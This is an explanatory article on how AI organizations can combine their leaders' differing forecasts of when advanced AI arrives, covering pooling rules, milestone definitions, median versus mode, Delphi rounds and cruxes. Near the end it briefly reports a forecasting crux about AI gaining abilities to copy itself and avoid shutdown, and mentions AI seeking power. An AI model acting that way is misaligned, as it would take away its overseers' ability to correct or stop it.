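# How AI organizations can combine their leaders' differing forecasts of advanced AI

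## The problem: several forecasts and one plan

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across the full range of mental work. The leaders of AI companies, and of the public institutes that test and oversee AI, make plans that depend on when AGI will exist. Leaders of the same organization often disagree about the date by years, sometimes by decades, but the organization needs one budget and one set of deadlines. Combining their forecasts into one is a case of opinion pooling, which means merging several people's probabilities into a single set for the group.

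### Two leaders, two milestones

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, have forecast when AGI will arrive. Shane Legg, the laboratory's chief AGI scientist, gave his forecast in a company podcast in December 2025. He put the chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, and guessed that it was about two years away (Google DeepMind, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, 2025). Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026). That October, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" and places the window at roughly 2028 or 2029.

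Legg and Hassabis are forecasting different events, so Legg probably isn't more bullish than Hassabis, even though the two statements make him look that way.

In the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He would test for it in two stages. The system would first take a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and failing any one would disqualify it. Then a team with full access to the system's internals would spend a month or more looking for an ordinary mental task it still can't do. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds have done, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

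Hassabis sets his standard near that upper level, requiring a system to have all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala describes the test Hassabis proposes, which is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people could not pass this test, so a system could meet Legg's minimal standard and still fall far short of Hassabis's.

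Legg has also given a rough distance between his two levels. In December 2025 he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarized the podcast. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would then follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's window closes in late 2029. On the harder milestone, then, Hassabis appears to be the earlier of the two by at least a year, which reverses the order that the headlines suggest. (Legg spoke ten months before Hassabis, though, and his own estimates may have moved since.)

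When people tell Legg that AGI is three, 15 or 20 years away, he often finds that they define it differently than he does, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. Matching numbers can also be misleading. According to Kanchwala, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. Hassabis also said "two to three years" 21 months later, but about a differently worded milestone.

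It is easy to lose track of the date from which such a phrase counts. A Chinese account of the October interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), compares the October forecast with two earlier ones. In April Hassabis thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. The June window ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October window runs from late 2028 to late 2029. The near edge moved earlier by about eight months and the far edge by more than a year and a half. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain. A planner who wrote "three to five years" in a document in June, without a calendar date, would now read it as a different forecast from the one Hassabis gave.

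### Timelines, cumulative forecasts and pooling rules

For planning, a person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a *milestone*, a defined event such as passing Legg's two-stage test. The probabilities add up to one, including some share for "much later" or "never". Hassabis has said in an interview that he holds a distribution of this kind, but a window of two to three years isn't enough to work out what it is. He might give the window a probability of 50% or 90%, and the two would justify very different plans.

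A *cumulative forecast* contains the same information in another form. For each date t, it gives the probability that T, the unknown date of the milestone, is no later than t. This probability starts near zero and never falls as t moves later. Legg's 50% by 2028 is one point on his cumulative forecast. That figure is compatible with the remaining 50% falling mostly in the two years after 2028 or mostly in the 2040s.

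In 2009 Legg published a chart on which, as Aigazine describes it, the probability of AGI starts close to zero in the early 2010s, climbs steeply after 2020 and passes 50% by the late 2020s. His most likely date fell in the mid-2020s, but the expected value, the average of all possible dates weighted by their probabilities, was nearer 2028. The expected value is later because a project can slip by decades but can't arrive before it starts, which gives the distribution a long tail on the late side. A leader asked for a date may give either of these, or the date at which the curve crosses 50%, and may not say which. Legg's central date has been unusually steady. He still named a year around 2028 in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

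A *pooling rule* is a function that combines several people's probability distributions over the same possible outcomes into a single distribution for the group (Dietrich and List, 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). In Dietrich and List's example, three climate experts assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a rise of more than one degree Celsius in the next 20 years. Plain averaging gives 0.5, as do some other formulas in this case, but in general the choice of formula changes the answer. Dietrich and List warn that the question of how to combine the probabilities "has no obvious answer" as soon as there is even mild disagreement.

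Their definition already rules out pooling Hassabis's statement with Legg's. The two are about different outcomes, and one of them contains no probability.

### Three invented leaders

In this hypothetical example, an AI company has three leaders, A, B and C, whose forecasts can be pooled because they cover the same milestone and the same three periods. The milestone is AI matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and each leader's probabilities for the three periods add up to one. The figures don't come from real executives.

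| Leader | By end of 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | After 2030 | Cumulative, by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

"After 2030" includes the possibility that the milestone is never reached. The last column shows the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030, which is the sum of the first two columns.

The three forecasts overlap more than they would appear to if each leader gave only a single date. A's probability passes 50% before the end of 2027, B's between 2028 and 2030, and C's after 2030. But C, the sceptic, still gives a 5% chance that the milestone comes by the end of 2027, and A gives a 10% chance that it has not come by the end of 2030.

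### What depends on the date

Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and unfold ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). Someone who expects that within three years will run an organization differently from someone who expects it in 20 years.

Security deadlines are one example. Suppose the invented company needs two years from December 2026 to protect its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system) against theft by a foreign state. The work would finish at the end of 2028. By A's figures, there is at least a 60% chance that the company will have something worth a foreign state's effort to steal before the protection is ready. The chance is at least 30% by B's figures and at least 5% by C's. A would pay a great deal to cut the schedule to a year. C might reasonably spend the money elsewhere,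 though 5% is hardly negligible when a theft could not be reversed.

The mix of safety research also depends on the date. Some projects aim at systems much like today's and can deliver within months, while others try to build theory from the ground up. A theoretical programme due to deliver at the end of 2030 would have a 0.90 probability of arriving after the milestone on A's forecast, 0.70 on B's and 0.30 on C's. For computing power, an early date favours signing contracts for chips and data centres now, and a late one favours waiting for cheaper hardware.

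In hiring, the public can see a connection between leaders' stated forecasts and their decisions. Legg has been recruiting a senior economist to lead research on the economy after AGI, Aigazine reports, and the post makes most sense if AGI may be only a few years off. Hassabis's own change of job also suggests a short forecast. In the accompanying memo, he wrote that he feels AGI is "close at hand", according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over its daily running. Neither decision proves that a forecast caused it, but both would look premature if AGI arrived 15 years later than forecast.

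The leaders can compromise on some of these choices, for example by giving a third of the research budget to long-range theory and the rest to near-term work. But a security deadline is a single date, and a company either signs a data-centre contract this year or doesn't. For those decisions, the leaders need a common set of probabilities, or one of them gets their way.

### A working figure or a shared belief

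Before A, B and C choose a formula, they have to decide whether its output will be what Dietrich and List call a *compromise* or a *consensus*. In a compromise, each person keeps their own opinion and uses the group's figure only when representing the group or acting for it. A consensus means that everyone adopts the group's figure as their own belief.

Suppose the three agree on a simple average, which gives about 0.32 for the end of 2027. If that figure is a compromise, C can sign a security plan based on it and tell a journalist that the true chance is closer to 0.05 without being inconsistent. If it is a consensus, C has agreed to believe 0.32, more than six times C's earlier estimate, and should bet and speak accordingly.

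There is a reasonable case for asking C to move toward the average. If C considers A equally well informed and equally good at judging such questions, a situation philosophers call *peer disagreement*, then A's 0.60 is evidence that C has missed something. That evidence is much weaker if C has found a specific mistake in A's reasoning or thinks A is too easily drawn to exciting conclusions. A rule that moves everyone to the average treats both cases the same.

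Consensus also has a practical drawback. Once all three leaders hold 0.32, the company has lost its record of who thought what, so it can't later check whether C was the better forecaster. It also has nobody watching for the signs that C would have noticed. A compromise is usually enough for planning, because the staff who schedule the security work need to know which number to use but don't need C to believe it. Consensus is more useful when leaders must defend the figure under questioning, say before a parliamentary committee, since a spokesperson who privately holds 0.05 will have trouble arguing for 0.32.

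### Accuracy or fair representation

The leaders also have to agree on what makes a pooled figure good. On what Dietrich and List call *epistemic* grounds, it should reflect the evidence and be as close to the truth as possible. On *procedural* grounds, it should represent the members' opinions fairly. These aims conflict most clearly when some members forecast better than others. Relying mainly on the better forecasters then favours accuracy, but fairness may require giving everyone equal weight.

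In the example, equal weights give a probability of 0.32 that machines will match experts by the end of 2027. If the company judged A twice as reliable as each colleague and gave A half the weight, the average would rise to about 0.39. C could object that the company had shortened its timeline by choosing different weights, and C would have a point about the procedure. A could answer that the date when machines match experts does not depend on who has a say in the forecast.

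Forecasting records offer limited help in judging whose forecast is more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. An organization whose board includes both company insiders and outside forecasters might therefore give the insiders more weight. But these results don't help A, B and C, because all three are company leaders and 18 months of near-term results are little evidence of how much probability to put on dates after 2030.

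Whether fair representation or accuracy should come first depends on the organization. A safety institute whose board members answer to different governments has a strong reason to weight their forecasts equally, because a member who feels outvoted by a formula may stop cooperating with the plan. A company deciding when its security must be ready has more reason to care about accuracy. The choice of aim also limits which formulas are suitable. Dietrich and List argue that averaging probabilities is defensible as a way to represent forecasts fairly but not as a way to make them accurate, even when the better forecasters get more weight.

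A, B and C would be better off writing down both answers before they exchange numbers. Once they see the table, each can quickly work out which formula and weights pull the result toward their own view, and they are likely to end up arguing about 2027 instead of principles.

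## Getting forecasts that can be compared

To get comparable forecasts, an organization defines a milestone that an outsider could judge and states what forecasters should assume. It then asks each leader for a full cumulative forecast, which gives the probability that the milestone will have been reached by each date, and collects the answers privately before anyone discusses them. Skipping a step can make two people who agree appear to disagree by years, or can hide a real disagreement.

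The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has written openly about running into most of these problems. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after breaking with OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, published separate forecasts in January and April 2026, and Brendan Halstead added a third set in August. The three work on the same model but still disagreed by years for most of 2026, much as A, B and C do.

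### A milestone that an outsider could judge

A, B and C are forecasting what AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI. The project also has two less demanding milestones. An Automated Coder is good enough that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

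Asking what a company would choose makes a forecaster consider the whole system, not just whichever skill comes to mind. But no company actually has to make that choice, and an outsider can't see what it would do. TED-AI has a similar weakness, because "virtually all cognitive tasks" has no exact boundary. The invented company should therefore add a test and name the judges. It could appoint three outside researchers to compare the AI's work with that of leading experts on 200 tasks from 20 fields. The milestone would be reached when they rate the AI at least as good on 190 of the tasks. These numbers are arbitrary, but they would give A, B and C the same milestone to forecast.

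The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and asked about full automation in two ways. They asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines could take over every occupation. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording.

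*Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025) quotes a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, who merged the questions about tasks and occupations. In the merged results, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski also found that the task results had been reported far more widely than the occupation results, so most readers saw only the earlier dates. All of these forecasts are now out of date, because the researchers gave them in 2023.

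If A had answered about tasks and C about occupations, nobody could tell how much of the gap between 0.60 and 0.05 came from their views of AI rather than the wording. All three should therefore answer the same written question. It would also help to ask each of them the other version, since a leader whose two answers are decades apart hasn't settled on what they are forecasting.

### Repairing a vague forecast

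In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", which it described as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The forecast is more specific than most, but it has no test for whether it came true, no firm deadline and no probability. In late 2025 the AI safety organization Redwood Research tried to supply all three in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

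For the test, Redwood Research inferred from Anthropic's descriptions what powerful AI should be able to do. It could do virtually all AI research and development without human help. Within most companies in most relevant fields, it could also do virtually all the scientific research that people can do remotely, and it could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. That deadline allows a few months beyond "early 2027".

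The probability took more guesswork. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but Anthropic's leaders had also used words such as "could", which might mean 25%. Redwood Research assumed about 50% and put its own estimate at around 6%. Those two numbers are about the same event and deadline, so the gap between them is a real disagreement. (The 6% is a year old and predates much of the evidence that moved other forecasters in 2026.)

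Waiting until July 2027 to check Anthropic's forecast is little help to someone planning in 2026, so Redwood Research also worked backwards to estimate what should happen sooner if Anthropic was right. AI would be speeding up research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost three times in June and about five times in September. By December, AI would do virtually all research engineering itself. Anthropic had not made these interim predictions, so they are a weak basis for holding it to account. A company can ask its own leaders for their interim predictions directly.

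Another weakness of the interim figures is that whether they prove right can depend on which measurement is used. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists several estimates of how much AI speeds up coding. A study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimated two times, and Anthropic staff gave an average estimate of four times in an internal survey in April. Progress was ahead of Redwood Research's figure for June according to the staff survey, but behind its figure for March according to the METR study. Forecasters therefore need to specify the measurement that will settle an interim prediction, as well as the number.

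### What the forecast takes for granted

A government might halt AI development, or the companies might agree to slow down. Some people allow for these possibilities when they give a date and others ignore them, often without saying which.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the AI Futures forecasters had been treating deliberate slowdowns inconsistently. Their supporting documents implied that they adjusted for slowdowns, but "some of us were explicitly assuming the opposite." In August 2026 they decided that all their future forecasts would assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than trying to guess the likelihood of various slowdowns. Their January and April figures therefore aren't strictly comparable with later ones, or even between forecasters.

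Ignoring the condition attached to a forecast can reverse the order of two forecasters. Suppose A forecasts 0.90 and B 0.70 for the end of 2030, both assuming no slowdown, and A sees a one-in-three chance of an international pause that would last beyond 2030. If A allows for the pause and B doesn't, A will report 0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60 and look more cautious than B, despite being more bullish about the technology.

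The company can avoid this by asking separately for the chance of the milestone by each date if nobody deliberately slows AI down, and the chance that somebody does. It needs both answers anyway, because a security team wants to know how soon dangerous systems could exist if nothing stops them, while a finance team deciding on a ten-year lease wants the overall odds.

### Asking for the whole curve

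In August 2026, each of the three AI Futures authors gave the dates by which they thought an Automated Coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three authors' 50% dates, or medians, are up to 26 months apart, but their 10% dates are within five months of each other and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Asking only for medians would therefore overstate their disagreement about the near future and badly understate their disagreement about the longer term. All three could back the same emergency security work for early 2027, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on whether to fund a research institute for 20 years.

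The best dates to ask about are the ones the organization's decisions depend on. Nobody asked A, B and C about the end of 2028, when the company's security work finishes, so the company could tell from A's forecast only that the risk of the milestone coming first was at least 60%. The company can also ask each leader the question the other way round, as in "by what date are you 50% sure the milestone will have been reached?", and follow up on any answer that doesn't fit the leader's others.

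Leaders who use a forecasting model should report what they believe, even if it differs from the model's output. Halstead's version of the project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident, partly because of factors that nobody had thought to include, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. In January, Lifland put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and TED-AI a year and a half earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

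### Three different dates from one forecast

The most likely year in a forecast, or *mode*, can differ from the 50% date, or *median*, as it does in Legg's 2009 chart. Suppose someone gives 22% to 2027, 18% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the other 40% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This person can truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year and still believe that the milestone will probably come later.

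A model can produce another date besides its median forecast. AI Futures is unsure about every input to its model, so it gives each one a range, runs the model many times with different draws from those ranges, and takes the median of the results. Setting every input to its median and running the model once is quicker, but the result, called the *median-parameter output*, can be far from that median.

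A toy model with two consecutive stages shows why. Each stage independently has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. The median for each stage is one year, so a single run with median inputs gives a total of two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both stages take one year. There is a 48% chance that one takes one year and the other takes five, for a total of six years, and a 16% chance that both take five, for a total of ten. The median total is therefore six years, three times the result of the single run.

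Newspapers mixed up all three dates in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Several outlets, including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror*, reported that the group had delayed its prediction. On 27 January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

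Some articles, the group wrote, wrongly implied that it had once been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with the new model's median-parameter output, and the *Washington Post* compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Reporters also attributed the dates that first appeared on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's inputs. Text in the corner of the page explained this, but the group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. The mix-up mattered because the two men's medians for TED-AI were then about four years apart, with Kokotajlo's at December 2030 and Lifland's at January 2035.

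Kokotajlo's forecast really had moved later. His median in April 2025 was 2028, so it had moved by about two and a half years, if "2028" means the middle of that year. Comparing his old mode of 2027 with his new median makes the change look like three and a half years.

The group's own records show how hard it is to fix this afterwards. The first median in its graph of Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts is 2070, a guess based on the 30% chance he gave in 2018 for human-level AI by 2040. Later medians come from remarks about a "point of no return", the automation of remote jobs and an "intelligence explosion", which may not all happen in the same year.

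### How a scenario came to be set in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his coauthor Lifland's was 2031, but many readers took 2027 to be the team's forecast.

Lifland explained how this happened in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team began writing in early 2024, when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. His median then moved later, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so the team kept 2027. The other members accepted that year because they all considered it one of the most likely. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been its mode and that its medians were somewhat later.

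Even the mode may have been later than 2027. In the forum thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a member of the *AI 2027* team said most of the team's modes were around 2027 or 2028. Another commenter objected that a writer who keeps asking what is most likely to happen next will reach the end too early. In the toy model, for example, the most likely length for each stage is one year, so a story written stage by stage ends after two years, although the most likely total is six. The team did write *AI 2027* one period at a time, but they threw out a full draft and started again, which gave them a chance to correct the overall pace.

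Lifland raised a related problem in the interview. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, someone who writes a story by always picking the most likely next month will never include it. But the event is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52).

A company that writes a planning scenario will also be tempted to keep an old date. It should print each leader's current median beside the scenario's year. Otherwise staff will treat that year as the forecast, as many readers of *AI 2027* did.

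### Collecting the answers in private, and all at once

Each leader should send their numbers, with a few lines of reasoning, to someone who has no stake in the result, and that person should release everyone's answers at the same time. If C hears A's 0.60 first, C may write down 0.15, and the company will never learn that C believed 0.05. The company should keep the original answers even if everyone later changes their mind.

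The AI Futures forecasters don't work this way, since they publish their forecasts and know one another's views. In August, Kokotajlo adjusted one input partly in deference to colleagues. They did try to choose their inputs without looking at the resulting dates, though Lifland looked at the results of a simplified model first. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

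Leaders also need to answer at about the same time. The AI Futures medians moved quickly in 2026:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | none yet |
| April | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | none yet |
| August | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

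In April, AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. At the same time, the TED-AI medians moved about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland. Between January and August, both men's dates for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier, but they were still about two years apart.

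The change in November was much larger than it looks in the table, because the milestone in the last row is harder. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder had been 2030.

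The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this the authors calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%.

The team also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This matches the invented company's milestone and first date, so the figures can be compared directly, as long as A, B and C also assume no slowdown. A's 0.60 is inside the range, B's 0.30 is a little below it, and C's 0.05 is far below. If C's forecast dated from August, the company would have to ask for a new one before interpreting the gap.

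### Signs that forecasts don't match

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people may mean by their AI "timelines": the date when a system gains some ability, when it changes the physical world, when AI takes over AI research, when humans can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, or when everyone is dead. A leader who talks about "how long we have left" could mean almost any of these. Mowshowitz's disagreement with the AI Futures team is easier to interpret because he uses their milestone and their year. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

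Most mismatches show up when someone reads the answers side by side, and a short follow-up question will usually fix them.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| A leader gives a date or a window with no probability | Ask for the chance of the milestone by each date on the company's list |
| Two leaders use the same word but expect different consequences | Ask each for an achievement that would only just fall short, then rewrite the definition |
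| A leader mentions regulation or a pause when explaining a number | Ask again with the condition stated, and ask separately how likely a slowdown is |
| "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year | Replace it with a calendar date |
| A leader's probability is lower for a later date, or higher for a harder milestone | Show the leader both answers and ask which one is wrong |
| The number comes from a model or from the company's public position | Ask what the leader personally believes |
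| The forecasts are weeks or months apart in age | Have everyone answer again in the same week |

Comparing forecasts takes more work when a leader will only forecast a different milestone, perhaps because they have thought about it for years. The company can then ask how long the gap between the two milestones is likely to be. Suppose B will only forecast the Automated Coder, and gives a 0.60 chance that it arrives by the end of 2027, 0.32 for 2028 to 2030 and 0.08 for later. B thinks that if the coder arrives in either of the first two periods, there is an even chance that AI matches top experts within the same period. If the coder arrives by the end of 2027 but expert-level AI doesn't, B gives a 0.80 chance that expert-level AI follows by the end of 2030.

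B's probability for expert-level AI by the end of 2027 is then 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. For 2028 to 2030 it is (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.32 × 0.50) = 0.40. The first term covers cases where the coder arrives by the end of 2027 and expert-level AI follows in 2028 to 2030, and the second covers cases where both arrive in 2028 to 2030. The remaining 0.30 falls after 2030. These are B's figures in the company's table, and the company can calculate them even if B never answers the original question.

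## Discussing the disagreement before combining

If A, B and C average their comparable forecasts right away, they will plan around a 0.32 chance of the milestone by the end of 2027 without knowing why A says 0.60 and C says 0.05. If A has seen something that C hasn't, an hour of conversation may improve the forecast more than any choice of formula. But conversation can also make people agree for bad reasons, and that is hard to undo.

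### What talking can change

At its simplest, discussion spreads private evidence. Suppose A has watched an unreleased model finish a research project that would take a skilled team a month, and tells C, who hadn't heard about it. C decides that such a result is four times as likely if the milestone is coming by the end of 2027 as it is otherwise. C's probability for the milestone was 0.05, which is odds of 1 to 19. C multiplies these odds by four to get 4 to 19, a probability of about 0.17.

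In theory this process should end in complete agreement, because the economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't go on disagreeing if they start from the same probabilities and all know one another's current ones. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result and the doubts about applying it. People rarely start from the same probabilities, and it is hard for everyone to be sure that the others' stated probabilities are honest. A may start from how steeply AI's test results have risen and C from how often new technologies arrive late, so they could share every document they have and still disagree widely.

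Leaders may also read the same document differently. METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert forecasting, partly because experts disagreed so much about what measurements of AI's research ability implied. Some expected an economic transformation if AI automated its own development, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

It helps to identify the kind of disagreement before arguing about it. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI-risk debates in a popular podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A written milestone should already have settled most definitional disagreements. A and C might then find that they agree on the facts, such as how much AI speeds up research today, but not on the causal question of how much faster progress would become if AI did all the research.

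Leaders can also think they are arguing about when advanced AI will arrive when they are arguing about what will happen afterwards. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagreed about those effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

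### Anonymous rounds or an open meeting

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets people exchange reasons without knowing whose they are. A coordinator privately asks each person for a forecast and an explanation. The coordinator then sends everyone an unsigned summary, usually the median, the spread and the main arguments. Everyone answers again, either changing their number or explaining why they haven't. The process ends when the answers change little between rounds.

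If A is the chief executive and begins an open meeting by saying "0.60", C has to contradict the boss to say 0.05, perhaps a month before A sets C's budget. Fluent speakers also get more influence than they deserve, and people find it awkward to drop a number they have defended in front of colleagues. In a Delphi round, nobody sees whether C changes position.

With only three leaders, though, forecasts are hard to keep anonymous. If the summary gives a range of 0.05 to 0.60, C will guess immediately who said 0.60. Adding six or seven senior researchers would make it harder to match forecasts to leaders and would bring in people closer to the work.

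Another weakness of Delphi is that people tend to move toward the median they have just read, whether or not anyone has given them a good argument for it. A narrower spread of answers in the second round therefore doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything. The coordinator can reduce this effect by sending only the reasons at first and holding back the numbers until everyone has answered again.

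Leaders can't question whoever wrote an unsigned paragraph, so some disagreements still need a conversation. A moderated call between two people is probably safer than a meeting of the whole leadership, provided both have already written down their numerical forecasts.

### Finding a question that would move both sides

A *crux* is a question that will be answered fairly soon and whose answer would change someone's forecast of the event they care about. Suppose the coordinator suggests asking whether outside evaluators will find, by the end of June 2027, that AI has at least tripled the pace of the company's research. A and C respond as follows.

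| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Chance of the milestone by end of 2027, if yes | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Chance of the milestone by end of 2027, if no | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Present forecast | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The weighted average of each leader's two conditional forecasts must equal that leader's present forecast. For A, (0.70 × 0.75) + (0.30 × 0.25) = 0.60, and for C, (0.10 × 0.32) + (0.90 × 0.02) = 0.05. The coordinator can therefore calculate the third row from the others.

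A and C are now 55 percentage points apart. They will be 43 points apart if the answer is yes and 23 if it is no. The expected gap is 37 points by A's odds and 25 by C's, so both should expect the answer to bring them closer. A review of the security budget would be worth scheduling for July 2027.

Many dramatic questions fail this test. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. The question has no value as a crux for Eve, because she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and such an attack wouldn't change that. Other questions are informative but would push two people further apart, because the same answer would move their forecasts in opposite directions or move one forecast much more than the other.

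### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for cruxes on a much larger scale. It ran an *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project in which opponents show that they can state each other's case fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it went.

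The institute recruited 11 people who were very worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. It also recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views and proposed cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls and started threads on a shared forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

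The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for about an hour's work each.

The two sides' forecasts barely changed. The sceptics' median chance of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Some of that drop had little to do with the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

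Misunderstanding explains little of this disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side's list of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own list. Some participants still thought their opponents had missed the point, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength. But a company whose leaders still disagree after a few meetings can't assume that a few more will lead them to agree.

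The cruxes were weak as well. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that, for a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would narrow their disagreement of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

Part of the reason is that a forecaster's possible future forecasts have to average out to the present one, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't expect to become much more worried. If there were more than a 10% chance that this sceptic would soon be above 1%, the present forecast would already be above 0.1%. The two groups also had different doubts. The worried group cared most about whether researchers could make AI behave as intended, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking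 power.

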